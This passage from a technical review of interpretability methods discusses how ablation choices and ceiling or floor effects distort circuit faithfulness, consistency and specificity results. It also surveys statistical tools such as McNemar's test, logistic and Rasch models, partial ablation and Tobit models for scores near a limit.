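| Clean | corrupt the circuit | score falls | near a ceiling it hardly falls, so the circuit looks unnecessary |
| Corrupted | restore the circuit | score recovers | near a ceiling, partial recovery looks complete |
| Clean | corrupt everything else | score stays high | near a ceiling, an incomplete circuit looks complete |
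| Corrupted | restore everything else | score stays low | near a floor, omitted components look irrelevant |

Miller and colleagues used the third test on Wang and colleagues' indirect object circuit, which had originally scored 87%. Wang and colleagues defined the circuit by its edges, but tested it by ablating whole heads with averages at the token positions outside the circuit. Miller and colleagues varied these choices one at a time:

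- Ablating edges instead of whole heads gave much higher faithfulness.
- Replacing activations with ones from other prompts gave lower faithfulness than replacing them with averages, though the difference was statistically significant only for whole heads.
- Ablating at every token position gave lower faithfulness than ablating only at the positions outside the circuit.

Edge ablation at specific positions most closely matches what Wang and colleagues claimed, and it gave a median well over 100%. Miller and colleagues find this worrying because Wang and colleagues would have been much less confident in the circuit if they had seen such a score, and might have chosen other edges. The median may be so high because edge ablation also cuts harmful connections between heads in the circuit.

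Faithfulness also rose steadily with the number of prompts used to compute the averages, and it depended on which name came first in the sentence. Averaging the ratios for separate prompts gave much higher values than dividing the averages, and some prompts had values in the tens of thousands of percent. Dividing by an intact logit difference close to zero would produce extreme values like these.

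Results also varied widely between prompts, so the circuit matched the network on average but not on many individual prompts. An average of 100% can result from 150% on half the prompts and 50% on the other half. Miller and colleagues recommend that researchers also evaluate the worst case.

Miller and colleagues don't think that one procedure is always right, because the ablation partly defines the task. They show this with a tiny transformer compiled from a known program, which reports what proportion of the characters so far are the letter x. One edge carries only the position of each token, which is the same in every prompt. Replacing its activation with one from another prompt therefore does no damage, and the edge isn't counted as part of the circuit, but replacing it with zero destroys the position information, so the edge is included. An earlier comparison tested search methods that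 use activations from other prompts, but it judged them against the circuit for zero ablation, so they seemed to make mistakes. When Miller and colleagues judged them against the circuit for the ablation they actually use, all three methods found it perfectly.

### Are circuits consistent and specific?

Li and Subramani study whether a task uses the same components from one prompt to the next, and whether those components matter more for that task than for others. They use five models with 2.6 to 4 billion parameters and six tasks, including addition, Boolean logic, indirect object identification and multiple-choice science questions.

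For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they scored all components with EAP-IG and kept the top 10%. A task's circuit consists of the components kept for at least half of its prompts. They repeated this with individual MLP neurons as the units, and again with relevance patching in place of EAP-IG.

They measure consistency by reuse, the average share of a prompt's own circuit that also belongs to the task's circuit. Necessity is the measure described earlier, the extra accuracy lost compared with a matched random ablation, as a share of intact accuracy. For specificity, let D(A, B) be the accuracy lost on task A when they ablate the circuit of task B. Then

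specificity gap for A = D(A, A) − average of D(A, B) over the other five tasks B

A gap of zero means that a task suffers no more from losing its own circuit than from losing another task's.

| | Components, EAP-IG | Components, relevance patching | Neurons, EAP-IG | Neurons, relevance patching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median reuse | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Average necessity | 0.56 | 0.11 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
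| Average specificity gap, in points | 0.7 | 5.4 | 29.4 | 26.8 |

Circuits of heads and MLP layers are consistent but hardly specific, and the reverse is true for circuits of neurons. The circuit found also depends on the search method. For the same task, the component circuits from EAP-IG and relevance patching shared only 23% of their combined members on average, whereas the EAP-IG circuits of two *different* tasks shared 56%.

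Li and Subramani found circuits using the log-probability of the right answer as the score, which saturates when the network is confident. Ranking components separately on each prompt limits the effect, because saturation mostly shrinks all the estimates on a prompt together. Saturation is a greater risk in their tests of the circuits, which use accuracy.

All five models got 100% on the indirect object task. Ablating the task's neuron circuit left accuracy unchanged, so the task shows no necessity or specificity at the neuron level. These neurons may not matter, or they may supply a large part of the correct answer's margin, but not enough for their removal to change any answers. Without this task, the average specificity gap for neurons under EAP-IG rises from 29.4 points to at least 35.

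Another experiment, on Gemma 2 2B, used features from sparse autoencoders instead of neurons. Ablating the 256 features shared by most of the indirect object prompts left accuracy at 100%, but ablating each prompt's own top 10% of features lowered the log-probability of the correct name by 12 to 20 nats. Li and Subramani conclude that the shared features encode the sentence template, while the features that select the name differ between prompts.

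This may be true, but the two ablations are hard to compare. The result for the shared features is an accuracy, which might not reveal a drop of several nats in log-probability, while the other result is a log-probability. The ablations also differ in size, because about 10,700 to 31,100 features received a score on each prompt. The top 10% therefore contains roughly 1,070 to 3,110 features, or 4 to 12 times as many as the shared set. Reporting the log-probability after ablating the shared features, with a control of the same size, would make the conclusion much easier to judge.

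Differences between tasks are harder to interpret than differences within one. The specificity gap compares two ablations of the same network on the same task, so a clearly positive gap is good evidence that the task's own circuit matters more to accuracy on that task. But the size of the gap depends on the margins, so a gap of 40 points on one task and 10 on another doesn't show that the first task's circuit is more specific. Boolean logic has the opposite problem from the indirect object task, because the models started at only 57% to 88% on a question with two answers, where guessing would get about 50%.

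The floor effect could also shrink the gaps. For neurons under EAP-IG, the average gap fell from 29.4 to 18.1 points when Li and Subramani included the top 30% of neurons in the circuit instead of the top 10%. This may be because larger circuits are less specific, but removing more neurons also brings accuracy closer to zero.

The tiny gap between component circuits under EAP-IG is probably not due mainly to a floor effect. In the two Gemma models, any two tasks' circuits shared at least 62% of their combined components, and the circuits for Boolean logic and the indirect object task were identical. Ablating either of those two circuits has the same effect, so no choice of score would show a difference between them.

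## Test designs and statistical models for scores near a limit

When Li and Subramani ablated the neuron circuit for the indirect object task, accuracy on 200 test items stayed at 100%. This result puts an upper bound on how often the ablation would change answers on similar items, but accuracy alone doesn't show how much the network's margin for the correct answer shrank.

### What a null result rules out

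Let p be the share of items on which an ablation would turn a right answer into a wrong one. The chance of seeing no such change in n independent items is (1 − p)ⁿ, and the 95% upper limit on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%. Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the limit is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. With 200 items, the limit is about 1.5%.

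Only items that the intact network gets right count towards n, because the others can't change from right to wrong. The items must also be independent, which is doubtful for prompts made by putting different names into a few templates. If 200 prompts come from ten templates, and all the prompts from one template change or stay the same together, there are only ten independent observations and the upper limit is 26%.

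To turn a limit on changed answers into a limit on lost margin, a researcher needs the intact model's margins and an assumption about how the component affects them. Suppose the component adds the same amount to every margin, and the intact margins are normally distributed with a mean of 4 logits and a standard deviation of 1. If ablation changes at most 1.5% of answers, the component adds at most 1.8 logits. With a mean of 8 and a standard deviation of 1.5, it could add as much as 4.7 logits.

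It also helps to check whether the test could have detected an effect of a given size. Šimkovic and Träuble (2019), in *Robustness of statistical methods*, did this for a dispute in psychology. A 2008 experiment had found that people judged moral transgressions less harshly after seeing words about cleanliness. A replication found no difference, and the original researcher blamed a ceiling effect, because many of its participants gave the maximum rating. Šimkovic and Träuble simulated ratings with the original effect built in and made the ceiling gradually more severe. At the replication's severity, they could still distinguish the effect from zero for all six moral dilemmas under one statistical model, and for five under another. They concluded that the ceiling was very unlikely to have hidden the effect.

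A researcher who has recorded the intact margins can easily run the same check for an ablation by subtracting the supposed contribution from each margin and counting how many become negative. In the example with a mean of 8 and a standard deviation of 1.5, subtracting 3 logits changes about one answer in 2,300. A test with 200 items would have a 92% chance of showing no change, so a null result would be almost no evidence against a contribution of 3 logits.

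### The same items before and after

Items differ in difficulty, so testing the intact and ablated networks on different items adds those differences to the result. Suppose the intact network gets 400 of 500 items right, and the ablated network gets 390 of a different 500 right. The standard error of the difference of two percentage points is 2.6 percentage points, so the drop could easily be due to chance.

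If the network answers the same items before and after ablation, the researcher can count the answers that changed in each direction. Suppose 12 went from right to wrong and 2 from wrong to right. If the ablation did no systematic harm, changes in either direction would be equally likely, and a split at least this uneven would occur only 1.3% of the time. This comparison, called McNemar's test, does not use the 486 items on which nothing changed.

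The same two-point drop could also come from 60 answers getting worse and 50 getting better. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 39% of the time, so there is little evidence of net harm. However, the component clearly affects the network's answers, since removing it changed 110 of them. Researchers should therefore report both counts, not just their difference. They should also run any control ablation on the same items.

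### Harder items and matched tasks

The most obvious way to avoid a ceiling is to use harder items, so that more margins lie close to zero. Ye did this by testing networks on longer lists than they had learned to sort. But harder items may depend on other components. Sorting eleven numbers after training on at most seven may require parts of the network that do little on short lists, and a component's effect on long lists may then be weak evidence of its role on short ones.

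When answers are a single token, a researcher can make the test harder without changing the items by requiring a margin of, say, 4 logits instead of any positive margin. In the earlier example of an easy test, with a mean margin of 4 and a standard deviation of 1.5, removing a component worth 1 logit lowered accuracy by 1.9 points. With the stricter pass mark, removing it lowers the share of items that pass from 50% to 25%. The network performs exactly the same computation under either pass mark, so the objection about other components doesn't apply. Harder items are still useful when the answer is a long piece of generated text, such as a mathematical solution, because it has no single margin.

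A researcher who wants to compare two tasks can select items so that the intact network scores equally well on both, but this may leave a very unusual sample. Suppose the intact network gets 990 of 1,000 items right on an easy task and scores 80% on a hard one. To bring the easy task down to 80%, the researcher could keep all 10 items the network got wrong and only 40 of those it got right, which discards 95% of the items. The network may have missed some of those 10 only because the question is ambiguous or the answer key has an error.

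Equal accuracy also doesn't guarantee equal sensitivity, because the margins may be more spread out on one task. It is better to pair each item from one task with an item from the other that has nearly the same margin before ablation. A difference in lost accuracy then can't come from different starting margins. The selection problem remains, though, because an item with a margin of 2 may be among the hardest on the easy task and among the easiest on the hard task.

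### Partial ablation

Partial ablation weakens a component instead of removing it completely. If h is its normal output and r the replacement value, the network receives

αh + (1 − α)r

where the strength α goes from 1 (intact) to 0 (fully ablated). The researcher lowers α step by step and reports the strength at which accuracy reaches a set level, such as 50%.

Partial ablation is most useful when removing a component completely takes the score to its floor. Suppose the margins have a mean of 4 logits and a standard deviation of 1, component A adds 8 logits to each margin, and component B adds 12. Removing either one leaves almost no right answers, so the two look equally important. Accuracy falls to 50% when the average margin drops by 4 logits, which happens when A is reduced to a strength of 0.5 or B to 0.67. That drop takes half of A's contribution but only a third of B's, so B contributes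 one and a half times as much.

Near a ceiling, partial ablation of a single component doesn't help, because weakening it normally does less damage than removing it. If a component adds 1 logit, for example, accuracy would stay above 99.8% as its strength is reduced from 1 to 0. The researcher can instead weaken a group of other components until accuracy falls to 50%, then repeat this with the component of interest removed. If the group adds 8 logits in total, accuracy reaches 50% at a group strength of 0.5 with the component present and 0.625 without it. Multiplying the difference of 0.125 by the group's 8 logits gives the component's contribution of 1 logit. This works only if the contributions are additive.

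The main objection to partial ablation is that half-strength activations may never have occurred in training. A later neuron might not respond to input below some threshold, and accuracy would drop suddenly at a strength that depends more on that threshold than on the component's contribution. Using an average instead of zero as the replacement value reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Plotting accuracy against strength at least shows whether the decline is gradual.

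Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, build graded removal into a method for taking networks apart. They split each weight matrix into a sum of simple matrices, called subcomponents, and train small auxiliary networks to predict a causal importance g between 0 and 1 for each subcomponent on each input. During training, they multiply the subcomponent by

m = g + (1 − g)r

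where r is a random number between 0 and 1. A subcomponent with g = 0.3 can therefore have any strength from 0.3 to 1. The output should stay about the same for every combination of these strengths, while a penalty pushes every g towards zero. The importance g is thus the lowest strength to which the subcomponent can safely fall. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey use the term "ablation curves" for the paths from the original network to one with all the inactive subcomponents removed.

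Requiring every combination to work should also reveal redundancy. Two subcomponents that can replace each other can't both have an importance of zero, because the training would then sometimes weaken both and change the output. For language models, the paper suggests measuring the change in output with KL divergence, which still leaves the method open to ceiling effects. In the earlier two-answer example, lowering the logit difference from 5 to 3 produced a divergence of only 0.03 nats. The penalty on importance could outweigh such a small change, and a subcomponent that adds 2 to the logit difference would then seem removable.

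The 2025 experiments used only toy models. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, applied a successor method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. The table gives the average loss per token when they used only the subcomponents, at various strengths. The last column gives the share of its training compute that the original model needed to reach the same loss.

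| Network | Loss (nats) | Share of training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents at full strength | 2.72 | 82% |
| Random strengths between g and 1 | 2.84 | 27% |
| Subcomponents with g = 0 removed, the rest at full strength | 2.94 | 12% |

The last column helps interpret small changes in a score that has levelled off. A rise of 0.13 nats is as large as the model's last improvement, which took almost three quarters of its training compute.

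Random strengths also miss the worst cases, so a curve averaged over them can look smooth even though some combinations ruin the output. Bushnaq and colleagues used an optimiser to search for the most damaging permitted strengths. The KL divergence from the original model was 0.83 nats after 20 steps and 25 nats after 160. They argue that complete robustness to such a search isn't necessarily desirable.

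### Standard tests near a limit

When scores have a ceiling, even a paired t-test can find a false difference if the two scores differ in spread. Wang and Li simulated pairs of scores with equal true averages, then capped them so that 10%, 20% or 30% of the first scores were at the ceiling. When the two scores had the same spread, the test found a false difference about 5% of the time, as intended. When the second score's standard deviation was 1.5 times as large, the false-positive rates with 100 pairs were 18%, 32% and 46%. With 500 pairs and 30% of first scores at the ceiling, the rate was 99%.

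This happens because a cap cuts more off the wider distribution and so lowers its average more. An ablation that makes performance more erratic without lowering it on average could therefore appear harmful, and more data would make that wrong conclusion look more certain. Ceilings can also hide real differences. With equal spreads and 100 pairs, the test underestimated a medium-sized difference by 15% at the mildest ceiling and 39% at the most severe.

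Šimkovic and Träuble ran broader simulations that kept the underlying difference between groups fixed and moved the scores towards a limit. In most cases, the tests went from almost always detecting the difference to almost never detecting it. A Bayesian t-test, which can also support the hypothesis of no difference, always ended up favouring that hypothesis. Equivalence tests, which check whether a difference is small enough to ignore, did the same for some distributions. An equivalence test of accuracy near a ceiling is therefore not reliable evidence that a component is unimportant.

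Discarding the extreme scores doesn't help either, since the trimmed t-test, which does this, performed worst of all the two-group tests. When the groups differed in two factors, all the methods missed more of the real interactions as the scores approached the limit. The standard F-test also gave false positives for interactions under two of the distributions when the floor effect was weak, so keeping scores away from the limit doesn't rule out false interactions.

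### Logistic regression and item response models

Logistic regression models the chance of a right answer, so its predictions can't go above 100% or below 0%. With an effect for each item, the model is

ln(pᵢ / (1 − pᵢ)) = aᵢ − bx

Here pᵢ is the chance of a right answer on item i, aᵢ is how easy the item is, and x is 0 for the intact network and 1 for the ablated one. The ablation lowers the log-odds of a right answer by b. The added assumption is that b is the same for every item.

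If each item has one answer before ablation and one after, the usual way of eliminating the item effects estimates b as the natural logarithm of the ratio of answers lost to answers gained. With 12 lost and 2 gained, the estimate is ln 6, or 1.79. With 12 lost and none gained, it is infinite. This problem is common near a ceiling, where few wrong answers could become right.

The meaning of "chance" is also unclear for a network that always outputs its top answer, because the network gives the same answer each time it sees the same item. The statistical model makes more sense if the researcher tests several wordings of each item or draws answers at random from the network's probabilities.

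Item response models come from educational testing, where many people answer many questions. The simplest is the Rasch model:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = θₖ − dᵢ

In an ablation study, θₖ is the ability of version k of the network, such as the intact version or the one without head A, and dᵢ is the difficulty of item i. The ablation effect is the difference between two versions' abilities. If the versions share enough items, their abilities can be estimated on the same scale even when their other items differ. The intact network could take additional hard items, and a badly damaged one additional easy items, to keep both scores away from the limits.

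This model assumes that each item is equally difficult for every version of the network, which ablation can easily violate. For example, removing a head that handles names makes items about names harder and leaves the others unchanged, and a single ability value can't represent that difference. More flexible models also let items differ in how sharply they separate high from low ability, but they still assume that each item's properties are the same for every version.

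Embretson (1996), in *Item Response Theory Models and Spurious Interaction Effects in Factorial ANOVA Designs*, used simulations to show that total scores can produce interactions that are absent from the underlying ability, especially when the test is too easy or too hard for the people taking it. Ability estimates from an item response model reduce this problem, but they depend on the assumption that log-odds are the right scale, so they can't be used to determine whether a removable interaction is real.

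### The Tobit model

The economist James Tobin introduced the Tobit model for data with a cut-off. It assumes that each observation has a true score drawn from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and that the instrument records any true score above a ceiling B as B. The model uses different formulas for the two kinds of observation:

- a score y below the ceiling contributes the normal density at y, φ((y − μ)/σ)/σ
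- a score at the ceiling contributes the probability of reaching or exceeding it, 1 − Φ((B − μ)/σ)

The best estimates of μ and σ maximize the product of these terms. In Wang and Li's simulations, their version for paired scores kept the false positive rate close to 5% and estimated differences with little bias. But the true scores they simulated were normally distributed, as the model assumes, so the results don't show how well it works for other distributions.

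The Tobit model suits a continuous score with a sharp cut-off, such as Rushing and Nanda's estimates of self-repair, where they limited each value to between 0 and 100%. If the original values are still available, analysing them is simpler than modelling what the cut-off removed. The model is wrong for a limit that belongs to the thing being measured, because there is no true score beyond that limit to recover.

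An average of right and wrong answers has no sharp cut-off. In the easy-test example, losing 1 logit lowered accuracy from 99.6% to 97.7%. Neither value is 100%, so a Tobit model would treat both as true scores and estimate the effect as 1.9 points, even though the ceiling has already compressed the difference. Šimkovic and Träuble distinguish a hard ceiling, which the Tobit model describes, from a soft one like this one. The Tobit model doesn't suit single answers either, because every answer is at a limit, so there are no scores in between from which to estimate the spread. Modeling the chance of a right answer is more direct.

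Wang and Li's own example comes close to this problem. They compared how many words from a list of 12 the same 96 people recalled on two occasions. The whole list was recalled by 33% of them the first time and 42% the second. The estimated improvement was 0.18 words with the ordinary test (p = 0.094) and 0.38 words with the Tobit model (p = 0.045). But the score is a count of right answers, and 11 out of 12 is already close enough to the maximum for a soft ceiling to matter. It isn't clear what a true score of 13 words would mean for a list of 12, so the larger estimate depends heavily on the model.

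| Model | Suitable data | Added assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression with item effects | right and wrong answers, ideally several per item | the ablation lowers the log-odds equally on every item |
| Item response model | many versions of a network with enough shared items | each item has the same difficulty for every version |
| Tobit model | continuous scores with a sharp cut-off | the true scores follow a normal distribution |

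### When every score is at the limit

None of these models can estimate an effect if every answer is right both before and after the ablation. In logistic regression, a loss of 5 in log-odds fits the data as well as a loss of zero if the items are easy enough. In an item response model, both versions of the network have infinite estimated ability, so the difference between them is undefined. In a Tobit model, the fit keeps improving as both means rise, whatever the gap between them. A Bayesian analysis would still produce an estimate of the lost margin, but it would depend almost entirely on the prior.

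Šimkovic and Träuble reach a similar conclusion for milder cases. A good analysis can replace a biased estimate with one that accurately reflects its uncertainty, but only a better measure can reduce the uncertainty caused by the ceiling. For an ablation with single-token answers, getting a better measure can be as simple as saving the logits from the same runs.
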